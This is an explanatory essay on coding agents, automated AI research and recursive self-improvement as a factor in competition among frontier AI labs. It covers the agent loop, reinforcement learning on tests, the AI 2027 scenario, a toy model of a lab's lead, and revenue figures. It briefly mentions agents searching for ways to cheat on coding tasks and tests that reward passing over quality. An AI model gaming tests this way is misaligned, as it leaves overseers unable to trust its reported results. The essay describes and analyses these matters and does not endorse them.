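# Coding agents and automated AI research in the competition among frontier AI labs

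## Coding agents, AI research and competition by specialisation

A coding agent is an AI system that is given a goal and then writes, runs and corrects code by itself over many steps. Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, sell coding agents to programmers and also use them in-house to develop their next models. This second use sets coding agents apart from the labs' other products, such as chat assistants, search and video. The lab with the best coding agent may also do research the fastest, and so may pull ahead in its other products too. The size of this advantage affects how hard the labs race one another and how much care they take over safety.

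The three main labs in this competition are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the Claude Code agent; OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, the ChatGPT assistant and the Codex agent; and Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the capabilities index in *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Smaller developers also compete, including Cursor, which sells coding tools and trains its own coding model, and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi.

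### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is built around a language model, which takes in and produces text but cannot open a file by itself. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, supplies tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of the tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

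Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code follows one small job through this cycle. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file called auth.ts. (A test is a short program that runs part of the software and checks the result.)

1. The model requests a run of the tests. Three fail, and the error messages go into the prompt.
2. The model requests the contents of auth.ts and of the file that holds its tests.
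3. The model requests an edit to auth.ts and then another test run. All three tests pass.
4. The model writes a one-line report and requests no tool, so the loop ends.

If the edit had been wrong, the new error messages would have gone into the prompt and the model could have tried again. A plain chatbot only returns code, and the user finds out whether it works. Larger jobs take dozens of tool calls or more. The model receives the job's history at every step, so a long job eventually fills the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. The harness then replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that early instructions can be lost when this happens.

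### Why code is easy to train on

Labs improve coding agents largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scoring is usually the hard part, because paying people to grade millions of attempts is slow and expensive, and graders disagree. Coding tasks largely avoid this problem because a computer can run tests and return a pass or fail within minutes.

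Coding agents can even produce coding tasks. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) started from working open-source software. Their agents removed the code behind a feature, wrote a description of what the feature should do, and built tests by running the original version and recording its behaviour. The tests for each task had to give consistent results, failing twice with the feature missing and passing four times with the original code restored. Other agents looked for ways to cheat, such as leftover copies of the deleted code. This left 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases.

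The team used the tasks to train Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5, which made 32 attempts at each task, scored by hidden tests. The training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for that task. If 8 of the 32 pass, the average is 0.25, so a passing attempt scores 0.75 above it and a failing one 0.25 below, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what the passing attempts did. If all 32 pass or all fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of software repairs not used in the training, the model's pass rate rose from 10.0% to 21.7%. On ProgramBench, where the model must write whole programs, the share of programs passing at least 95% of their tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%.

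Few other kinds of work can be checked automatically the way code can. A test suite can't measure whether an essay is good, for example. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, found that training a model on its own output works where a machine can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, but that results degrade elsewhere.

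Tests are still an imperfect score. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program can pass them all and be insecure or unreadable. Two attempts that both pass can also differ a great deal in how sensibly the agent looked for the bug, so *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a further score to tell them apart. The tests may also be wrong. According to *SWE-RM* (2025), automated pipelines build most of the training tasks and nobody checks the quality of the tests. Reinforcement learning is therefore best at producing code that passes tests, which overlaps heavily with producing good software but rather less with doing good research.

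### How a lab develops a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, and training sets the billions of numbers inside it. Training typically starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict enormous quantities of text, and continues with reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same order on a smaller scale, with further pretraining to deepen an existing model's knowledge of code, then large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks. All of this uses compute, the chips and computing time that labs need to train models, run experiments and serve users. Compute is the labs' main expense. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

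Between large training runs, researchers look for changes that will improve the next run. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks this work into more than sixty tasks under six phases. (O*NET is the US database that economists use to split occupations into tasks.) The table shows each phase of an invented project, in which a team suspects that its model makes mistakes in long calculations because it saw too few worked examples in training.

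| Phase | What it covers | In the invented project | Mostly code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Pick this weakness over a dozen others | No |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Plan which examples to add and what comparison would show an effect | Partly |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write the programs that generate and filter the examples | Yes |
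| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Train two small models, one with the new examples and one without, and restart them when they crash | Largely, apart from looking after the hardware |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Work out whether the difference is real and would survive in a much larger model | Partly: code produces the charts, and someone has to interpret them |
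| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Persuade colleagues to put the examples into the next big run | No |

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research, from writing code to choosing experiments. So far it has followed the right-hand column fairly closely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the text that coding agents produced for the company's researchers into Epoch's phases. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, the agents were producing more text in every phase, and their output for technical help and monitoring runs had grown notably, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

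The volume of text is a poor guide to importance, though. A one-paragraph decision about which experiment to run may save or waste a month of compute. Speeding up one phase also doesn't make up for slowness in another. If agents make Build ten times faster but Decide stays as slow as before, Decide soon holds up the project. A lab can therefore have a superb coding agent and still spend almost as long as before on most of its research. Only measurement can establish how well agents do on research tasks, as opposed to coding tasks.

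### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that the "self" is only structural. A single model doesn't have to rewrite itself, and in practice one generation of models helps people build the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2008 with popularising the term. Yudkowsky was extending the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

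People use "recursive self-improvement" for very different amounts of automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, sets a much looser standard for automated AI research, requiring only that a system can meaningfully contribute to developing frontier models. Automated AI research has already arrived by that standard. It is less confusing to treat recursive self-improvement as a spectrum and call it "full" only when no human takes part.

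According to Anthropic, its staff wrote their own code until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025 agents wrote and edited whole files, and by mid-2026 they were running code and handing hours of work to other agents. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, while people still chose the goals. Epoch AI uses a finer scale to rate automation one research task at a time. At 0 AI adds nothing, at 3 it does large chunks under close human direction, and at 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. A lab can score 4 for debugging and 1 for choosing what to study.

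Cunningham and colleagues show that even complete automation of AI research need not make progress keep accelerating. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as a lab needs less compute to reach a given level of capability. If the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed, a 1% improvement in efficiency makes the AI systems that help with research more capable, which speeds up further discoveries, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas, which slows them down. Progress accelerates without more researchers or compute only if the net effect raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. If that rate rises by less than 1%, the growth rate of efficiency falls over time.

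A lab gains on its rivals if its agents make its research faster than theirs, even if the speedup falls far short of an intelligence explosion.

### Specialisation, and the exception to it

Rival firms can often avoid the most intense competition by being good at different things. Take two labs, A and B, and two markets, coding and chat. Serving a customer costs either lab $10 a month. Customers will pay up to $50 a month for an excellent product and up to $20 for a mediocre one.

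If both labs are excellent at coding and chat, their products are interchangeable, so they undercut each other until the price reaches $10 and neither makes a profit. Suppose instead that A is excellent at coding and mediocre at chat, and B is the reverse. In coding, B can at best sell its mediocre product at cost, which gives a customer $20 of value for $10. A has to match that $10 gain, so it can charge $40 for a product worth $50 and make a $30 profit. B earns the same $30 per customer in chat. Neither lab has much reason to enter the other's market. If A spends heavily to bring its chat product up to B's standard, the price of chat drops to $10 and A earns nothing from the investment.

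This arrangement relies on B being safe in chat as long as A stays out of it. Suppose that A's coding agents speed up all of A's research, so that its chat product gains $15 in value relative to B's every year without any special effort. After one year, A's chat product is worth $35 to a customer. B has to cut its price from $40 to $25, which halves its profit per customer to $15. After two years, the products are equal and B makes no profit. After three, A takes the market. B can work this out at the start, so its best response may well be to compete for coding immediately, even at a loss. Specialisation no longer prevents direct competition, because the lab that wins coding gains an advantage in all the other markets.

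The $15 is made up, and the conclusion depends on it. If research speed depends mainly on compute, better coding agents might add only $1 a year. If B can buy A's agents, or copy them within a few months, even a large gain might leave B no worse off relative to A.

The real labs have never divided the field this neatly. *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress*, a September 2025 essay in the Interconnects newsletter, described Anthropic as fully committed to code and OpenAI as financially tied to supporting ChatGPT. But OpenAI had just released GPT-5-Codex, a version of its main model specialised for coding, so even then the two were competing for the same customers.

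People disagree about the real-world equivalent of that $15, and so hold three different views of the competition. The first is that the lab that leads in coding will win the wider race, because its agents speed up its research and the advantage spreads to every other product. The second is that coding is one profitable market among several, and a lab can lose it and still prosper. The third is that the feedback from coding to research is real, but either scarce compute limits it or rivals soon share it.

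## The case that leadership in coding decides the wider race

The argument that the leader in coding will win the wider race has five steps:

1. Better coding agents do more of a lab's research.
2. The lab's research therefore goes faster.
3. Faster research improves the lab's models in every domain.
4. The lab keeps enough of this gain to stay ahead of its rivals.
5. So no lab can afford to leave coding to a competitor.

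A lab could satisfy the first three and still gain nothing on its rivals, if their research sped up just as much.

### I. J. Good's machine

I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* argued that an intelligence explosion would follow from building a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so people would not need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to control it.

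Good's argument requires a machine that beats people at everything, but it doesn't depend on competition. The claim about coding agents requires a much less capable machine, since an agent can speed up research while still being worse than people at most things. But the claim also requires the speedup to favour one lab over the others.

### Agents do more of the research

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, assumes that much of AI research is software engineering. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, Ball imagines a lab with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for improvements to existing methods and 200 look for new ones. Both groups spend much of their time writing code, running experiments and analysing the results, so agents could take over much of their work. Ball admits that models tend not to have great research ideas, but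 a researcher who does have them could test far more of them by using many agents as junior researchers.

In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic's research institute give figures from inside the lab. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Favaro and Clark warn that real training runs have not become 52 times faster, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The improvement on the same task in one year is still very large.

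The evidence that models can choose what to do next in research is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

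Favaro and Clark reply that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Labs mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that. Even if Claude never develops good judgement, people can concentrate on choosing directions and leave the rest to it. Clark expects Claude to develop that judgement too. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

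The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took longer to be convinced. Early in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He changed his mind mainly because of mathematics, where AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. AI did this without being much good at asking deep new questions. Patel thinks that weakness matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of settled conjectures has limited value to them. A lab mainly wants a training recipe that works, even if it finds one by working through thousands of well-defined problems.

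### Research speeds up, and every product benefits

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that the main cause was AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. (Amodei treats this as a reason to slow down.)

How much agents could speed up research is very uncertain. Ball cites Amodei's figure that each lab becomes about four times as efficient in its use of compute every year. If gains rose in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many automated researchers would mean ten times the annual improvement. Ball thinks this is unlikely because human researchers may already have been finding most of the practical gains. In that case, agents might double the rate of improvement or raise it by a fifth. In Ball's most pessimistic case, agents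 only make discoveries sooner that people would have made anyway.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent figure from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues take to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

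*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) argues that a lab that speeds up its research with coding agents would also improve its chat assistant, because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting all kinds of text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those methods now help in many other fields. A lab whose agents find a better way to train models can therefore use it in all its products.

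Cindy Wu objected that someone still has to decide what to measure and build data and tasks that measure it without letting the model cheat, which Wu considers most of the work. Patel replied that researchers already have general measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also paid for a study comparing training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and the data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating it artificially. This took no expertise outside AI research, so an agent that is good at AI research might be able to do it too.

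This is a decent answer for pretraining, but some skills may need data that nobody has collected. Ball's example is a robot that learns physical work from recordings of human perception. Automated researchers can't gather such recordings by writing code. The advantage from coding agents should therefore spread quickly to text and software products, and more slowly to anything that depends on new data from the physical world.

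### How the leader pulls away in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), a forecast written as a scenario, describes in detail how one lab could stay ahead. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals start 3 to 9 months behind. OpenBrain trains its models above all to help with AI research, because by automating more of its research than its rivals do, it can move faster than both its American competitors and DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese lab.

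The table shows how fast OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that get more capability out of the same compute. A speed of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's newest agent | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, good at well-defined coding tasks | 1.5 |
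| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top experts at research engineering | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after further improvement | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human AI researcher | 50 |

In the AI 2027 scenario, progress speeds up much less than the amount of labour would suggest. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast as a person, but its algorithms improve only 4 times as fast as usual because other parts of the research are bottlenecks and extra coding brings diminishing returns. Growth in compute accounts for about half of ordinary AI progress and continues at its usual rate, so even if algorithms improved 10 times as fast, overall progress would be only about 5 times as fast.

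OpenBrain protects its position by keeping its best agents to itself. It doesn't release Agent-2, and the public gets a cheaper, weaker version of Agent-3 about four months after OpenBrain's own researchers start using the full one. By July 2027, other American labs have released agents that approach what OpenBrain had in January. They are still about six months behind, roughly where they started. But at the speeds in the table, OpenBrain has made more than two years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in those six months, so a lag that once left the other labs with slightly worse products now leaves them with far worse ones.

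In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent steals Agent-2 in February and is only two months behind in August. Even so, its agents speed up algorithmic progress 10 times, while the American agents speed it up 25 times.

This is a fictional scenario, and its authors have changed their minds several times about how soon it could happen. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median dates were somewhat later. By AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A lab reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

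After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that a speedup of 1.7 was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now forecast that AI will probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had estimated less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. A model that is this far off after three months isn't reliable for forecasting the next year. The revisions also concern when AI will automate research, and the leader could lose its advantage however soon that happens.

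### A simple model of the lead

Whether the leader pulls away depends on two opposing rates. The following model is only an illustration. Let G be the leader's lead, measured in months of progress at the pace labs managed before they had agents. The feedback strength, k, is the monthly rate at which the lead enlarges itself because the leader's better agents speed up its research. The catch-up rate, s, is the monthly rate at which it shrinks because rivals copy, buy or rediscover what the leader has. The lead then changes at the rate

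dG/dt = (k − s) × G

and after t months it equals the starting lead multiplied by e^((k − s)t).

With a lead of 3 months and a k of 0.04, the leader gains about 0.12 months from its agents in the first month. If s is 0.02, rivals take back about 0.06 months, so the lead grows. If s is 0.06, they take back about 0.18 months, so the lead shrinks.

| k | s | Lead at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 48 months |
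|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The leader has equally good agents in all three rows. So even if a lab's agents do speed up its research, it can be wrong to expect its lead to grow.

Finding k requires knowing how much faster a lab's research goes when its agents are a month more advanced. The total speedup from agents isn't enough, because if this month's agents and last year's both doubled the speed of research, the leader would gain nothing from having newer ones. Scarce compute would also lower k, because better agents don't help much when their experiments have to wait for chips.

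The estimates of Anthropic's progress allow a rough guess at k. Besides the speedup of 1.7 for November 2026, Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 for May in one version of their forecast. Over those six months, the speedup rose by 0.5 while the lab made nearly nine months' worth of ordinary progress. The speedup therefore rose by about 0.06 per month of ordinary progress, which would make k about 0.06. If the May figure is right, the low end of METR's range for November would put k close to zero, and the high end would put it at nearly twice 0.06. The guess also assumes that better models caused the whole rise, although staff may simply have learned to use agents better or started running more of them.

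Estimating s requires knowing how soon the leader sells its best agents to rivals, how easily rivals can copy a finished model, and how quickly ideas leak. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of the company's algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. OpenBrain lowers s by keeping Agent-2 off the market, but the theft of the model erases much of its lead at once.

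The history of a lead gives some evidence about the two rates together. The scenario put the best Chinese lab about six months behind in mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the real gap at about four months on a general index of capabilities, though its authors suspect that the index understates it. If such a gap, measured in months of ordinary progress, stays the same while agents improve, s must be about as large as k.

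### A permanent lead, or merely a valuable one

People who call coding decisive may mean two things. The strong claim is that the leader in coding gets a permanent lead, large enough to settle the whole contest. The weak claim is that coding matters more to a lab than the revenue from coding suggests.

The strong claim holds only if k stays above s for a long time, and probably only if k also rises. If k stays at 0.04 and s at 0.02, a lead takes almost three years to double, so rivals have plenty of time to respond. OpenBrain gets its overwhelming lead because its research goes from 1.5 to 50 times the ordinary speed in under two years. Experts disagree about whether such an abrupt speedup is likely. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert at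 more than 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%.

Even an intelligence explosion might not make the lead permanent. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues consider a case in which AI makes algorithmic progress 100 times faster. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AI systems would run out after 18 to 37 days. The leader would then stall while its rivals kept advancing. To stay ahead, it would have to use its temporary lead to gain a lasting advantage. In the scenario, American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could be enough to leave an opponent blind and defenceless.

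Amodei has made a version of the strong claim, about countries rather than labs. In an essay on chip exports to China, quoted at length in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, Amodei wrote that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Amodei called this a possibility and said it was unclear whether the advantage would last. Amodei also assumed that export controls would deny China millions of chips, and American labs have no such barrier between them. Favaro and Clark expect that if one lab paused alone, another would become the front-runner, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent lead unless the leader never pauses.

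The weak claim can be true even when rivals are catching up. Suppose s is 0.06 and k is 0.04. The lab's 3-month lead then falls to 1.9 months after two years. Without feedback from its coding agents, the lead would fall to 0.7 months. The agents preserve more than a month of lead in everything the lab sells. This benefit doesn't appear in the coding business's accounts, so a lab that judged its coding agent by sales alone would invest too little in it.

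This is enough to explain why a lab would not want to leave coding to a competitor, and the large labs have not done so. According to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, Google set up a special team after some of its researchers concluded that Anthropic's coding tools were better. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who is directly involved and wants AI that improves itself, told staff in a memo that "we must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution". OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, to free compute for other models, and is openly trying to build an automated AI researcher. Brin's memo and OpenAI's plans suggest that both labs take seriously the idea that better coding agents speed up AI research. But coding agents also make money, so both would have reason to chase Anthropic even if the agents did not help their research.

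## The case that coding is one profitable market among several

Programmers and their employers spend heavily on coding agents, and a lab with a worse agent loses that revenue. If revenue is the only reason labs compete over coding, a lab can lose the coding market, as it might lose image generation, and still do well from its other products.

### Why coding pays

Labs charge business customers mainly by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. A coding agent uses a huge number of tokens because the model receives the history of the job again at every step. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile of the company, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. At those prices, a chat question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs 1.4 cents. A coding job in which the model reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000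 costs $10, about 700 times as much. Anthropic charges less for text the model has already read, so the real gap is smaller. An employer may still find $10 cheap if the job would have taken a programmer an afternoon.

Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, calculated that one programmer used about $1,200 worth of tokens with Claude Code and $980 with Codex in a month, on two subscriptions costing $100 each. By April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped giving companies that kind of discount and were charging them the full price for each token.

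Consumers bring in much less. Willison notes that in February ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users but only 50 million paying subscribers. At $10 to $20 a month, a lab would need 1 to 2 billion subscribers for four years to cover $1 trillion of infrastructure. At $200 a month, it would need about 100 million. According to Sacra, Anthropic has signed contracts for about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due in the year after September 2026. A company that owes this much needs customers who spend heavily, whatever it believes about recursive self-improvement.

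Customers also notice when coding agents improve. The 2025 Interconnects essay on coding argued that each new model let programmers do something they couldn't do before, whereas chat had been good enough since GPT-4 and few people gain directly from better theoretical mathematics.

A good coding agent can also become an office product, since it can automate anything a person does by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic sells Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that hides the code from the user. Anthropic says customers adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Skill at coding can therefore help a lab's other products without speeding up its research. The extra revenue is small so far, though, as business users of Claude who don't write code spend less than $75 a month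 on average.

### How much of the labs' income comes from coding

In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, to list its shares on Nasdaq. Sacra's summary of the prospectus and its November amendment gives revenue of $4.6 billion for all of 2025 and $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company's revenue per dollar spent on compute, including compute for training new models, rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter. In the third quarter, revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.72 and the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after about $2 billion in charges for matching donations. Anthropic as a whole is therefore close to breaking even while paying to develop its next models.

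Sacra divides this revenue by how customers pay, with 79% from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026. This split doesn't measure how much revenue comes from coding, since a bank can pay by usage to summarise documents and a programmer can have a subscription.

Older figures suggest that Claude Code brought in roughly 18% of Anthropic's revenue. In February 2026, Anthropic put Claude Code's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at more than $2.5 billion. GIC, a Singaporean fund that invested in Anthropic that month, put the whole company's at $14 billion.

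The full share from coding is larger, because other companies pay to use Claude in their own coding tools. Willison cites a report from August 2025 that Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot alone supplied $1.2 billion of the $4 billion that Anthropic was then earning a year, or 30%. Their share has probably fallen since. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that the five largest customers together supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Coding probably brings in well over 18% of Anthropic's revenue, and could bring in more than half.

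Figures for the rival tools are less reliable. *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO*, an online post, gives 5 million weekly users for Codex in June 2026 and more than $3 billion in annual revenue for Cursor. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, which is an investor in Anthropic and so has an interest in a high number. Menlo surveyed 495 American business decision-makers in November 2025 and estimated that Anthropic had 54% of the corporate market for AI coding.

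OpenAI and Google have much larger audiences than Anthropic. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September, and Sacra says the Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that in 2026, 30% of American internet users would use ChatGPT weekly, 21.8% Gemini and 5.4% Claude.

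Yet Anthropic probably earns more than OpenAI. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at about $100 billion in July. Sacra estimates Anthropic's share that month at $65 billion, which would leave OpenAI with about $35 billion. Anthropic would then have been earning nearly twice as much as OpenAI, with an American audience less than a fifth the size of ChatGPT's. This is strong evidence that businesses, many of them buying coding agents, are currently worth far more to a lab than consumers.

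OpenAI and Google can also earn money from their audiences in other ways. OpenAI has tested adverts in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT, and Google can put Gemini into its search engine, Chrome, Android phones and office software. Anthropic has no advertising business, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no plan for one in the prospectus. Anthropic has also stayed out of image generators, browsers and shopping tools. All three labs sell coding agents, but they have specialised to some extent, with Anthropic concentrating on companies while OpenAI and Google reach far more of the public.

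Google could probably withstand losing in coding. It invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, so it profits from Anthropic's success. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which take a fee. Losing in coding would be harder for OpenAI, because most of its users don't yet pay.

### Pressure from cheaper models

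If coding is an ordinary market, customers should move to cheaper agents once those are good enough. Some are threatening to switch. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant described a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

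Many of the cheaper models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The Chinese lab Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American companies already rent out access to it. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Kimi, which lets it serve customers without paying Anthropic. In December, Amazon released Ergo, another open-weight model. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

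Whether Ergo is a bargain depends on how much its failures cost to fix. Suppose a company has 100 jobs, and the better model costs $10 a job while the cheaper one costs $1 but fails 20 more times. The cheaper model saves $900, or $45 for each extra failure. The company should buy it if a programmer can fix each failure for less than that, but should pay for the better model if each fix takes half a day. Labs with expensive models can therefore keep their customers for difficult work while losing much of the easy work.

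Anthropic has already cut some prices, which it estimates reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, but growth slowed to 47%, from 144% the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to Claude models that customers disliked at a time when OpenAI's were impressive. Sacra says companies often pay for both labs' models and move work between them after each release.

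A lead in coding sales is therefore quite easy to lose, which is a good reason to doubt that one lab will dominate the market. But a lab's researchers can keep using its best agent no matter how many customers leave. A price war would cut the profit from coding without making the agent less useful for research.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan, who leads a research group at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the world in the same way. They think it may transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change how they work.

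Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025 and handed most of its coding to Claude within about 15 months, so slow adoption elsewhere doesn't show that a lab will be slow to use its own agents. If coding agents give the leading lab little advantage, it must be because AI research is hard to speed up.

In a Substack note on a chart of automation at Anthropic, Narayanan warns against treating delegated tasks as evidence of faster progress, let alone of recursive self-improvement. At many companies, AI can now write nearly all the code. These companies release software moderately faster, not at the explosive rate people once expected, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. Claude Code was involved in 25% of Uber's code changes in one quarter, but Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in an interview that Willison quotes that he couldn't connect this to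 25% more useful features.

Narayanan expects AI research to go the same way. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task, they can hand it to an agent. That leaves people with the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify, such as noticing that two experiments contradict each other and deciding which to doubt. Even if agents did every specified task, people would still limit the pace of research.

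Narayanan also points to what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could make this worse, because researchers who use the same models tend to arrive at the same ideas. He thinks it is too early to tell whether this will hurt labs that rely heavily on AI for research.

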